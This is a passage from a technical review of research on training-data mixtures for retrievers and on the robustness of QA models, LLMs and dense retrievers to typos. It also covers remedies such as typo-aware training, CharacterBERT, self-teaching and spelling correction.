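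In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether every dataset in such a mixture is useful. They started with 15 datasets containing 1.6 million training pairs and retrained a retriever, E5-base, leaving out one dataset each time. They evaluated it on 14 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

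| Removed from training | Average on BEIR | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.519 | 0.595 |
| ELI5, questions from a Reddit forum | 0.525 | 0.593 |
| SQuAD | 0.518 | 0.598 |
| TriviaQA | 0.520 | 0.595 |
| Natural Questions | 0.517 | 0.553 |
| MS MARCO passages | 0.508 | 0.551 |
| Eight datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA | 0.529 | 0.593 |

Removing eight datasets left 680,000 pairs and raised the average by 0.010, or one point. SQuAD made almost no difference, so this larger mixture doesn't show the harm that Karpukhin and colleagues expected from it. For Google queries, the most useful training data was other real queries. Removing MS MARCO's Bing queries lowered the score on Natural Questions by 4.4 points, about as much as removing Natural Questions itself.

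Thakur and colleagues used BEIR scores to choose which datasets to keep, so the one-point overall gain from pruning is probably larger than it would be on new tests. About four fifths of the net gain came from two of the 14 test sets, one on COVID-19 research and one on arguments about controversial topics. Pruning made almost no difference on Google queries.

Some training datasets also looked essential only because BEIR tests the same task. Leaving ArguAna, a set of arguments and counterarguments, out of training lowered the average BEIR score by 1.3 points. The score on ArguAna's own test fell by 21.8 points, which is enough to account for the whole drop in the average.

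Bad labels may partly explain why some data hurts. Some passages marked as wrong in the training data answer the query. Thakur and colleagues used language models to look for such false negatives in the seven remaining datasets. They found at least one in more than half of the MS MARCO examples, about a third of the Natural Questions examples, and only about 6% of the HotpotQA examples. Real queries are often broad, and MS MARCO's editors saw only a few passages for each one. For the query "name meaning yin and yang", many unmarked passages are correct. So some of the apparent disadvantage of training on search queries could come from their labels rather than their wording.

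Marking these passages as correct raised E5-base from 0.508 to 0.515 on 16 BEIR datasets, and a larger retriever based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B from 0.504 to 0.518. On Google queries, the larger retriever improved from 0.597 to 0.623, but E5-base fell from 0.595 to 0.591. The language model that made the final decisions agreed only moderately with human judges, and a weaker model may do damage. *ARHN* (2026) compared open models for similar work and found that the smallest relabelled about twice as many passages per query as the largest, with results consistent with more mistakes.

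Some newer methods adjust each dataset's share of the training examples instead of dropping whole datasets. In *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers*, Doshi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever briefly on each dataset and measured how much its error on a set of target queries changed. They then drew more training examples from the datasets that helped more. On a collection of 32 datasets, this improved nDCG@10 by 0.94 points over proportions that experts had tuned by hand. The method needs development queries from the target, so a developer adapting a retriever to real searches still has to collect some real queries.

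Doshi and colleagues also found that similarity to the test data is by itself a poor guide to choosing training data. Retrievers for fact-checking, financial questions and HotpotQA all benefited from MS MARCO as well as from their own training data. Two methods that favoured datasets with gradients similar to the target's did no better than equal proportions on the 32 datasets. The researchers argue that poorly aligned gradients don't necessarily make a model worse, so the conflict test is a warning sign but not a reliable way to decide what to remove.

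Other recent results show that neither small nor large mixtures are always better. *KoVRE* (2026) describes a retriever for Korean document images that got worse on both of its benchmarks when its developers added a set of Korean text queries to the mixture. The Southeast Asian text model in *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) scored 0.800 when trained on the full mixture, and between 0.714 and 0.755 when trained on only parts of it.

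Removing individual examples can cause a different problem. In *OPERA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the training pairs whose query and passage the retriever already rated as similar. Averaged over eight datasets, nDCG@10 rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.537, but the share of relevant passages among the top 20 results fell from 0.530 to 0.512. The filter had removed some queries entirely. When the researchers kept every pair but drew the better ones more often, both scores improved, to 0.545 and 0.534. Such a strict filter is risky for search queries because it may discard those whose wording differs most from the passage, such as the query about the Saints' "symbol".

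## The same questions typed again by people

Most of the comparisons so far changed the wording of the questions, and often the passages and answers. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) changed only the typing. They had people retype SQuAD questions, then gave models the mistyped questions with the original passages. The typing errors lowered four models' F1 scores by an average of 2.4 points. This drop is small compared with the 24.8 points by which Sen and Saffari's SQuAD model trailed the Google model on Google queries.

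### Retyping 1,190 questions

Three annotators retyped 1,190 questions from the first version of SQuAD, which has only answerable questions. They could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct mistakes. For example, "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" Of the retyped questions, 51.6% differ from the original by at least one character and 25.7% by at least two.

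For comparison, a program added typos to the same questions. It selected each word with a probability of 25% and replaced one letter in each selected word with a neighbour from the same row of the keyboard. The Lama question became "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

Ravichander and colleagues tested four models trained on clean SQuAD questions: BiDAF, BiDAF with ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa. They scored the models by F1.

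| Model | Original questions | Retyped by people | Artificial typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 68.33 | 57.78 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.38 | 73.32 | 63.80 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 81.84 | 73.64 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 83.37 | 76.97 |

The artificial typos lowered scores by 11.1 points on average, more than four times as much as the human ones. RoBERTa's score fell the least in both tests, although BERT scored slightly higher on the original questions, so a model's score on clean text doesn't reliably predict how well it handles typos. BiDAF's score fell the most even though it processes the individual letters of each word, which one might expect to help.

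### Why the artificial typos cost more

The main reason is that the program damaged more words, about 25% of them compared with about 9% for the annotators. If the loss were proportional to the number of damaged words, the human errors would have cost

11.1 × 9 / 25 ≈ 4.0 points

The real loss was 2.4, so the human errors also seem to have been milder per word. Some, like the extra capital in "WHat", probably did no harm.

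The program also changed almost every question. The chance that it leaves an 11-word question unchanged is 0.75<sup>11</sup>, or about 4%, while the annotators typed 48% of the questions perfectly. All of the loss from human errors therefore comes from the other 52%, an average of 2.4 / 0.516 ≈ 4.7 points per changed question. According to Google, one query in ten is misspelled. If those misspellings do about as much harm as the annotators' errors, typos would lower these models' scores by roughly 0.5 F1 averaged over all queries, provided the models are given the right passage. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for typos to explain much of the gap between SQuAD and Google queries.

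The effect of typos also depended on which words contained them. BERT's score fell by 6.7 points when every function word (conjunctions, pronouns and articles) had a typo, and by 11.7 when every noun and adjective did. This fits the word-matching shortcut that Sen and Saffari's models seemed to use, since matching "Lama" narrows the search much more than matching "a". But Ravichander and colleagues don't say how many words of each kind the questions contain, so part of the difference could come from the number of typos.

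Deleting words hurts BERT's score more than misspelling them. BERT scored 67.8 with all function words removed, a loss of almost 17 points, and 66.0 with all nouns and adjectives removed. The model can apparently still get some information from a misspelling such as "wjat" for "what".

In another test, Ravichander and colleagues took common misspellings from a list on Wikipedia, kept those that looked like typing slips, and put them into 2,716 questions containing at least one of the words. BERT lost 6.1 points, close to the loss of about 5.5 points per changed question when people did the typing.

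### The missing question mark

Removing all punctuation from the questions lowered BERT's score from 84.7 to 79.2, and removing only the final question mark lowered it to 79.6. That drop of about 5 points from a single character was nearly twice the drop caused by all the annotators' typing errors. Presumably almost every question in BERT's SQuAD training ended with a question mark, and the model had come to depend on it.

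When Ravichander and colleagues added question marks to questions transcribed from speech, BERT's score rose by 6.5 points. This finding is more useful for search than the typo result, because people rarely type a question mark into a search box. Missing question marks may account for a few of the points that models trained on SQuAD lose on Google queries. If so, the queries would be easier than they look, and adding question marks would be a simple fix.

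Speech lowered scores much more than typing did overall. When annotators read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them, BERT scored 67.1, a loss of 17.5 points. BERT lost 4.7 points on questions that Google had translated into English from German, and 13.6 on those it had translated from Thai.

### Three kinds of repair

Ravichander and colleagues tried to recover the lost points by correcting the spelling, borrowing words from the passage, and training BERT on both the clean SQuAD questions and noisy copies of them.

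| BERT with | Original questions | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.66 | 81.84 |
| Spellchecker | not reported | 83.25 |
| Names borrowed from the passage | 84.78 | 82.22 |
| Nouns and adjectives borrowed from the passage | 84.77 | 82.60 |
| Training on artificial typos | 83.89 | 82.22 |
| Training on transcribed speech | 83.41 | 82.43 |
| Training on typos, speech and translations | 80.64 | 78.55 |

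An ordinary spellchecker did best, recovering half of the 2.8 points that BERT had lost. Its effect on clean questions is unknown, but it could well lower scores there, since spellcheckers sometimes wrongly change unusual names.

To borrow from the passage, the program compares each question word that doesn't occur there with the passage's words, counting the letters it would have to change. Turning "determied" into "determined" takes one added letter, an error rate of about 0.1. If the closest word is within a threshold of 0.5, the program substitutes it. This recovered 0.8 points for nouns and adjectives without lowering scores on clean questions.

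The method would probably do worse on real search queries. They contain many correctly spelled words that aren't on the page, so the program could replace "form" with "farm" because only one letter differs. The program also needs the right passage before it can repair the question, so it can't help a search engine find that passage.

Training on artificial typos raised the score on artificial typos by 4.4 points but on human typing by only 0.4, and it lowered the score on clean questions by 0.8. On 1,190 questions, 0.4 points is about five correct answers, so the gain could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it would outweigh the loss only if at least about two thirds of all questions came from people typing as carelessly as the annotators. Training on transcribed speech helped slightly more with human typing than training on artificial typos did, and training on all three kinds of noise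 together lowered every BERT score in the table.

Noise still hurts a model that was trained on noisy text. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Text Data*, mistyped 5% of the characters throughout SQuAD 2.0, including the training data, and BERT's F1 fell from 71.8 to 65.0. That error rate is much higher than the annotators' 1.8%.

### Errors the annotators couldn't make

The annotators could see the correct spelling, so none of their misspellings came from not knowing it. Such errors are common. Ravichander and colleagues read 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a site where people put questions to one another, and found 124 unintended misspellings. They classed only 31 as typing slips. The largest group, 55, was missing or misplaced apostrophes, which are probably harmless, but the rest included "warrenty" and "peice". A person looking up an unfamiliar name may get several letters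 wrong, in ways that can't be explained by hitting a neighbouring key.

In another respect the design is too harsh. People can normally see what they type, and many of them fix it.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) uses real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history, which are closer to errors of ignorance. The mistakes lowered the scores of nine language models by between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average over six languages. The paper tested tasks such as finding names in a text, not question answering, but the losses are similar in size to those from retyping.

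Typing errors can be much worse in other writing systems. For *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), three people retyped each Chinese question in a set, with a required minimum speed and no corrections allowed. Chinese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the characters from a list. One typist swapped the letters of "er" (two) and got "re" (hot), which turned Detroit's Second Baptist Church into nonsense. In the reading comprehension questions, 17.4% of the characters were wrong, about ten times the rate in the English experiment. Judges who compared these errors with automatically generated ones found the human errors more plausible 87.5% of the time.

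Retyping also preserves the full sentence, so the experiment contains no keyword queries or new abbreviations. The experiment doesn't measure how typos affect search, a problem researchers have addressed with typo-robust retrievers.

### Typos and newer language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that language models answering without search still lose accuracy to typos, but the size of the loss varies widely between tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with typos that imitate human typing. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores over four tasks, including arithmetic and yes/no questions about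 a passage. The scores below are percentages, and those from Zhu and colleagues are for typos that replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

| Test | Words with a typo | Model | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, English | 10% | Gemma models | 56.4 | 57.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, English | 10% | Qwen models | 62.3 | 58.8 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 5% | GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
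| Suresh and colleagues | 5% | GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | GPT-5.4 with thinking | 90.5 | 75.8 |

None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the typos are all artificial.

The results disagree partly because Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers, while Zhao and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues did not. A reader can guess what "expkains" means, but can't recover "48" once it has become "84" in an arithmetic problem. Zhu and colleagues looked at arithmetic problems that four open models had solved without typos, and found that swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if the swap changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Part of the loss they measured therefore comes from questions that nobody could have recovered, rather than from a failure to read typos.

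Typos in numbers may also explain why two studies disagree about which typos do the most harm. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and kept typos out of the numbers. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, and swapping two letters lowered them by less. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, swaps did more harm than neighbouring-key errors on arithmetic for all four of their main open models, but less harm on the passage questions.

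Those passage questions are the most similar to the 2021 experiment, although here the typos could also fall in the passage. GPT-5.4's score fell from 88% to 77% when letters were replaced with neighbouring keys, and to 87% when letters were swapped. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, and the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did not fall on a similar sample. The 11-point drop is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has trouble reading passage questions with a few typos.

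When Hu and colleagues also varied the number of typos, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained one, then fell steeply. The 2021 annotators made errors in about 9% of words, so models like Hu's would probably handle most of their questions. This is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-4o mini, which lost 7 points when 5% of the words had typos and only 6 more when the share rose to 75%.

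The surface form of the question seems to matter less for these models than it did for BERT. Removing capitals and punctuation together lowered the five models' scores by about 1.8 points on average, and removing articles and prepositions had almost no effect. The second test differs slightly from removing function words in the BERT test, because it kept question words such as "who".

Both groups trace the damage to subword tokens, the whole words or pieces of words into which most language models divide text. A common word is usually a single token, but a one-letter typo breaks it into several pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues found that changes to a question did more harm when fewer of its original tokens remained, while adding new tokens did little harm. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that filler words such as "um" were almost harmless,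 even though they make the question longer.

It is unclear whether letting a model reason before it answers helps. Hu and colleagues found that, with thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B's loss from neighbouring-key typos fell from 6.8 points to 1.8 on 164 arithmetic problems. For GPT-5.4, thinking increased the average loss from 9.3 points to 14.7. Damaged numbers can't fully explain this increase, because it was largest on a task that involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text. But the difference between GPT-5.4 with and without thinking is about 23 answers out of 400, so neither result is strong evidence.

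Spelling correction has become a less dependable remedy, at least in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spellchecker recovered 30% of the performance lost on passage questions when typos came from hitting neighbouring keys. When letters were swapped, it lowered performance further because it often chose the wrong dictionary word. Asking the model to correct the text itself cut accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed for the answer. Correcting only the question, as in the 2021 experiment, would avoid that failure.

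Some developers now train on mistyped questions. According to the report on the Arabic-centred model *Jais 3* (2026), "Users do not type like benchmark questions." Its developers included 5,131 altered questions in the final round of fine-tuning, some with typos and others with mixed dialects or false premises. These make up 0.007% of the tokens in that round. An earlier Jais model had already recovered the intended question almost every time, except when the error produced another real word. A spellchecker would also miss many of those errors, because every word is spelled correctly.

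## Misspelled queries in neural search

A typo does far more damage when a system has to find the right passage than when it is given the passage with the question. Ravichander and colleagues' reading models lost about 6% of their F1 score on the questions that annotators had mistyped. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) put a single typo into each MS MARCO query, and the ranking score of a dense retriever fell by 52%. That retriever was trained on about 503,000 real Bing queries, so training on search queries doesn't by itself protect a model against typos.

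### The size of the loss

The ranking score is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10, the measure behind Ren and colleagues' results. Each query counts as 1 divided by the rank of its first correct passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. Suppose a retriever puts the right passage first for one query, fourth for another and twentieth for a third. Then

MRR@10 = (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.42

or 42 when multiplied by 100, as all the scores below are. The measure is harsh, because a slip from first to second place costs as much as a fall from second place to nowhere. Researchers therefore also report recall@1000, which for MS MARCO is roughly the share of queries whose right passage is anywhere in the first 1,000 results.

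Zhuang and Zuccon added a typo to each of 6,980 queries held back from training. They picked a word of more than three letters and inserted, deleted or replaced a letter, swapped two neighbouring letters, or substituted a letter from a nearby key. The dense retriever's MRR@10 fell from 29.6 to 14.1 and its recall@1000 from 94.0% to 71.2%. For about 23 queries in every 100, the right passage dropped out of the first 1,000 results, so no later step could recover it. The kind of typo made little difference: MRR@10 fell by 48% for a deleted letter and by 54% for a replaced letter or a swapped pair.

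They also tested a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the list. Its score fell from 37.9 on clean queries to 25.0 on misspelled ones, partly because the retriever had already missed many of the right passages.

The loss also occurs with other retrievers and with Google queries. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) gave each word of a query a 20% chance of a typo. Their MS MARCO retriever's score fell from 28.1 to 15.1. On Natural Questions, the share of Google queries with an answer in the top 20 passages fell from 78.2% to 64.0%.

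These figures apply only to queries with typos, and most queries have none. If one query in ten is misspelled, as Google reports, the first retriever would lose about 0.1 × 15.5 ≈ 1.6 points averaged over all queries, or 5% of its score. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, moving a retriever from Google queries to Bing queries produced a gap of 16.4 points, about ten times as large. The comparison is rough because the two retrievers differ, but it suggests that typos explain only a small part of the average loss between datasets, even though the loss on a misspelled query is large.

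### Few typos in the training queries

Training on MS MARCO probably does so little to protect models against typos because few of its queries contain them. Zhuang and Zuccon searched the dataset by hand and found very few. They guess that its creators removed most of them, although the filter that Bajaj and colleagues describe selects queries by purpose, not spelling. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, also say the training data has few or no misspelled queries. Neither paper gives a count.

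The rarity of typos casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' suggestion that typos helped make Bing queries less useful than NewsQA's questions for training a SQuAD model. They used an earlier, smaller version of MS MARCO, which may have been less clean. But if typos were about as rare in that version, they can't have made much difference.

One of the remaining misspelled queries is "sydeny climate". The retriever with ordinary training didn't return the right passage in its first 1,000 results.

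### From one letter to the wrong passage

BERT's fixed list of subword tokens contains "information", so that word becomes one token with one vector. The list doesn't contain "infromation". Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) show in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* that BERT splits the misspelled word into the four tokens "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". Each token has its own vector, learned from all the other words in which it occurs, and none of them means anything like "information".

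A typo usually changes a large share of the tokens in a short query. The MS MARCO queries averaged seven tokens, and a single typo changed two or three of them in 77% of cases and always changed at least one.

BERT then combines the tokens into one vector for the whole query. Because every token influences the result, the pieces of the misspelled word also affect how the model represents the words around it. The passage vectors don't move, since the system computed them in advance. Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, and that the clean query is (1, 0), the right passage (0.9, 0.3) and a wrong passage (0.5, 0.8). The scores are

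right passage: 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.9

wrong passage: 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.5

If the typo moves the query to (0.4, 0.7), they become

right passage: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.57

wrong passage: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76

and the wrong passage now ranks first. With 8.8 million passages to choose from, even a small movement can bring many wrong ones closer than the right one.

Zhuang and Zuccon checked these steps on real queries. The more tokens a typo changed, the less similar the misspelled query's vector was to the original query's vector, and the further MRR@10 fell. This is a correlation, and typos that change many tokens may also tend to occur in long or unusual words, but the result fits the explanation well.

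Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared their retriever with a program that deleted the misspelled word. Deletion worked well when the word was unimportant, but leaving the typo in worked better when the word was important. They attribute that advantage to typos that leave most of a word intact. For example, "robustness" consists of the tokens "robust" and "ness", and "robustnessd" only adds a third token, "d".

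The effect of a typo depends heavily on which word it is in. In one experiment, random typos lowered the MS MARCO score to 15.1, typos outside common words such as "the" lowered it to 11.8, and typos in phrases that also appeared in the right passage, typically names, lowered it to 10.5. The score also fell further when the misspelled word was rare in the training queries. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 experiment, about 300 queries did better with a typo, usually because the typo was in an unimportant word.

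Hardly any passage contains "sydeny", so BM25 can match only on "climate" and can't distinguish Sydney's climate from any other city's. BM25 loses only the misspelled word, but the error can change how a dense retriever encodes the whole query. In the 2021 experiment, misspellings reduced BM25's MRR@10 by 36%, from 18.7 to 12.0, and the dense retriever's by 52%.

Typos hurt BM25 less than they hurt a BERT retriever, but the gap shrinks when the typos fall on less common words. In the 2022 experiment, which kept typos out of common words, BM25 lost 49% of its score and the BERT retriever lost 58%. BM25 gives common words little weight, which probably explains why the earlier typos hurt it less. The BERT retriever still scored higher on the misspelled queries, at 13.6 against 9.5.

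Neither method can easily handle a typo that produces another real word. If someone types "apply" instead of "apple", BM25 matches passages containing "apply", and BERT receives a single ordinary token.

A retriever that does better on clean queries can still be vulnerable to typos. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues tested SimLM, a stronger retriever with no special training for typos, and its score fell from 41.0 on clean queries to 23.6 on misspelled ones. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports smaller losses for general-purpose retrievers built on large language models.

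### Training on misspelled copies

The simplest remedy is to put typos into the training queries. In Zhuang and Zuccon's typo-aware training, the retriever is trained on either the original query or a misspelled copy, chosen at random with equal odds. The correct passage stays the same, and so does the loss, which penalises the retriever unless the correct passage outscores a wrong one by a set margin. This training raised the score on misspelled queries from 14.1 to 21.9 and left the score on clean ones practically unchanged (29.6 before, 30.0 after). The right passage for "sydeny climate" moved up to rank 127, which is a large improvement but still too far down the results for anyone to read.

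Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas trained their retriever with DPR's loss instead, L<sub>P</sub>(q) = −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct passage for the query *q*. For a misspelled copy, *q′* takes the place of *q*. But training on misspelled copies never tells the model that *q* and *q′* are the same query, so they added a contrastive loss that does. It has the same form as DPR's loss, with the misspelled copy in place of the correct passage and other queries *q*<sup>−</sup> in place of the wrong ones:

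L<sub>C</sub> = −log [ e<sup>s(q, q′)</sup> / (e<sup>s(q, q′)</sup> + Σ e<sup>s(q, q⁻)</sup>) ]

The loss is low when a query and its misspelled copy have similar vectors and other queries' vectors are far away. When the passage loss included no misspelled copies, adding this loss raised the score on misspelled queries from 15.1 to 19.4. Typo-aware training, the simpler method, reached 22.0 alone and 22.8 when combined with this loss, so it gave most of the gain by itself.

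### CharacterBERT and self-teaching

If splitting words causes the trouble, one solution is to keep them whole. CharacterBERT, a version of BERT, builds a single vector for each word from its letters. Its vector for "infromation" can therefore resemble that of "information", because the two words have the same letters in nearly the same order. Each query takes only about a millisecond longer.

Switching an existing search system to CharacterBERT means recomputing every passage vector. When Zhuang and Zuccon used CharacterBERT for the queries and ordinary BERT for the passages, the results were significantly worse than with CharacterBERT for both.

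In the same paper they introduced self-teaching, which relies on the retriever's own ranking for the clean query. For each training query, the retriever scores a set of candidate passages and turns the scores into probabilities:

S(p | q) = e<sup>s(q, p)</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>s(q, p<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

It does the same for the misspelled copy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

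L<sub>KL</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> S(p | q′) × log [ S(p | q′) / S(p | q) ]

Suppose there are three candidates. The clean query gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the misspelled one gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With natural logarithms,

L<sub>KL</sub> = 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.25 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 0.54

If training moves the misspelled query's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.02. It reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

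A retriever could also make the two sets identical by ranking badly for both queries. The full loss therefore includes the ordinary passage loss for the clean query:

L<sub>ST</sub> = L<sub>P</sub>(q) + L<sub>KL</sub>

Zhuang and Zuccon treat the clean query's probabilities as fixed in the KL term, so this term changes only the misspelled query's ranking. The likely advantage over typo-aware training is that the misspelled query gets a target for every candidate passage, whereas the labels in MS MARCO usually mark only one passage as correct.

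Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, extended this to dual self-teaching. Besides ranking passages for a query, the retriever learns to rank queries for a passage. This is meant to keep a misspelled query away from other queries that happen to lie nearby. With the weights they chose, the loss is

L<sub>DST</sub> = 0.25 L<sub>P</sub> + 0.25 L<sub>Q</sub> + 0.4 L<sub>KL,P</sub> + 0.1 L<sub>KL,Q</sub>

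where P stands for ranking passages and Q for ranking queries. The KL term for passages is the one that matters most for typos. Without it, the score on misspelled queries fell from 26.0 to 22.8, while dropping the KL term for queries lowered it only to 25.7.

Tasawong and colleagues also used 40 misspelled copies of each query where earlier methods had used one. This added 0.9 points and increased the training time from 18 hours to 31. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, made fuller use of such copies by averaging the contrastive loss over all *K* of them:

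L<sub>M</sub> = −(1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> log [ e<sup>s(q, q′<sub>k</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>s(q, q′<sub>k</sub>)</sup> + Σ e<sup>s(q, q⁻)</sup>) ]

With 40 copies, this method raised a contrastive retriever's score on misspelled queries from 17.0 to 17.8. Applying the same idea to dual self-teaching raised the score from 25.9 to 26.1, which suggests that more copies of the same artificial typos brought little further improvement.

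### Results on artificial and real typos

Papers on these methods start from slightly different retrievers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Tasawong and colleagues retrained the main methods under the same conditions. The MS MARCO columns below show MRR@10, and the DL-Typo columns show nDCG@10 on a set of real misspelled queries.

| Encoder and training | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, artificial typos | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, as typed |
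|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 33.1 | 14.3 | 68.2 | 27.6 |
| BERT, typo-aware | 33.4 | 22.7 | 68.2 | 39.8 |
| BERT, typo-aware and contrastive | 33.5 | 23.4 | 66.8 | 38.7 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 33.3 | 23.7 | 67.7 | 39.2 |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | 33.6 | 26.0 | 67.3 | 43.2 |
| CharacterBERT, ordinary training | 32.1 | 16.2 | 64.3 | 26.8 |
| CharacterBERT, typo-aware | 32.6 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 41.4 |
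| CharacterBERT, typo-aware and contrastive | 33.0 | 26.3 | 67.7 | 46.6 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 33.2 | 27.4 | 65.0 | 46.9 |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 33.2 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 52.9 |

Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT added only 1.9 points on artificial typos under ordinary training, compared with 3.1 when both encoders had typo-aware training. Keeping a misspelled word whole apparently isn't enough if the model hasn't been trained on typos. None of the methods lowered the score on clean MS MARCO queries, whereas Ravichander and colleagues found that training BERT on noisy questions made it slightly worse at reading clean ones.

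Zhuang and Zuccon built DL-Typo for their 2022 paper because all the earlier tests had used artificial typos. They took 60 misspelled queries, with corrections supplied by people, from a public collection based on AOL's search log. They ran the misspelled and corrected versions of each query through seven retrieval systems and judged every passage that any system placed in its top ten, an average of about 64 passages per query. They rated each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfect).

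The gains on artificial typos carry over mostly, but not fully, to the real typos in DL-Typo. With BERT, dual self-teaching recovered 62% of the points lost to artificial typos and 38% of those lost to real ones. With CharacterBERT, it recovered 79% and 70%. These percentages come from different scores, so they can't be compared exactly. DL-Typo has only 60 queries, so small differences on it mean little, such as typo-aware training's 0.6-point lead over self-teaching with BERT.

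DL-Typo is also an easier test of carry-over than it sounds, because its queries contain the same kinds of error that Zhuang and Zuccon's program makes. They chose 15 queries for each of four kinds: an inserted letter, a deleted letter, a replaced letter, and two neighbouring letters swapped. This selection includes few or no errors made by people who don't know the spelling.

Zhuang, Shou and colleagues used a much larger set from a commercial search engine, with 31,719 test queries and about six real misspelled versions of each. They concluded that training on artificial typos does work for real ones. But the set included a misspelling only if the company's spellchecker could correct it and the user had clicked on the same passage as people who typed other versions of the query. It would therefore leave out misspellings so bad that the search failed.

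The same group moved the typos to an earlier stage of training. Before their model, ToRoDer, learned to search, they gave it passages in which they had hidden some words and misspelled others. The encoder had to compress each damaged passage into one vector. A deliberately weak second model then tried to restore the original words from that vector, which it could do only if the vector contained information about them. After further training that included self-teaching, ToRoDer scored 40.8 on clean MS MARCO queries and 38.3 on misspelled ones, a loss of 2.5 points. On DL-Typo, which contains real typos, the score fell further, from 68.4 to 59.8.

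### Correcting the spelling first

Search engines commonly correct the spelling of a query before searching. How well this works depends almost entirely on the spellchecker. In a 2022 paper, Zhuang and Zuccon compared pyspellchecker, a free program that follows fixed rules, with Microsoft's commercial checker for Bing.

The free program raised a BERT retriever's MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 13.6 to 23.1, but lowered it on clean queries from 32.5 to 27.6 because it "corrected" words that were already right. If *x* is the share of queries with a typo, the program breaks even when

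9.5x = 4.9(1 − x)

which gives x ≈ 0.34. With typos in one query in ten, it would make the average result worse.

Microsoft's checker hardly affected clean queries and raised the score on misspelled ones to 30.3, compared with 26.3 for CharacterBERT with self-teaching. The difference was much larger on DL-Typo, where Microsoft's checker scored 71.6 and CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 47.3. The BERT retriever scored 72.2 on hand-corrected queries, so the checker recovered nearly all of the loss caused by misspellings. The checker relies on a large amount of web text and data from Bing's users, which few developers have. CharacterBERT with self-teaching did about as well as the free program on DL-Typo and better on MS MARCO, without a separate step.

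Newer retrievers now do as well as retrievers paired with commercial spelling checkers, at least on artificial typos. In *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model, ToCoTR, first to correct misspelled passages and then to search. It scored 31.3 on misspelled MS MARCO queries. Sentence-T5, a retriever built on the same language model, scored 18.5 on its own, 29.9 with Google's spelling correction and 30.5 with Microsoft's.

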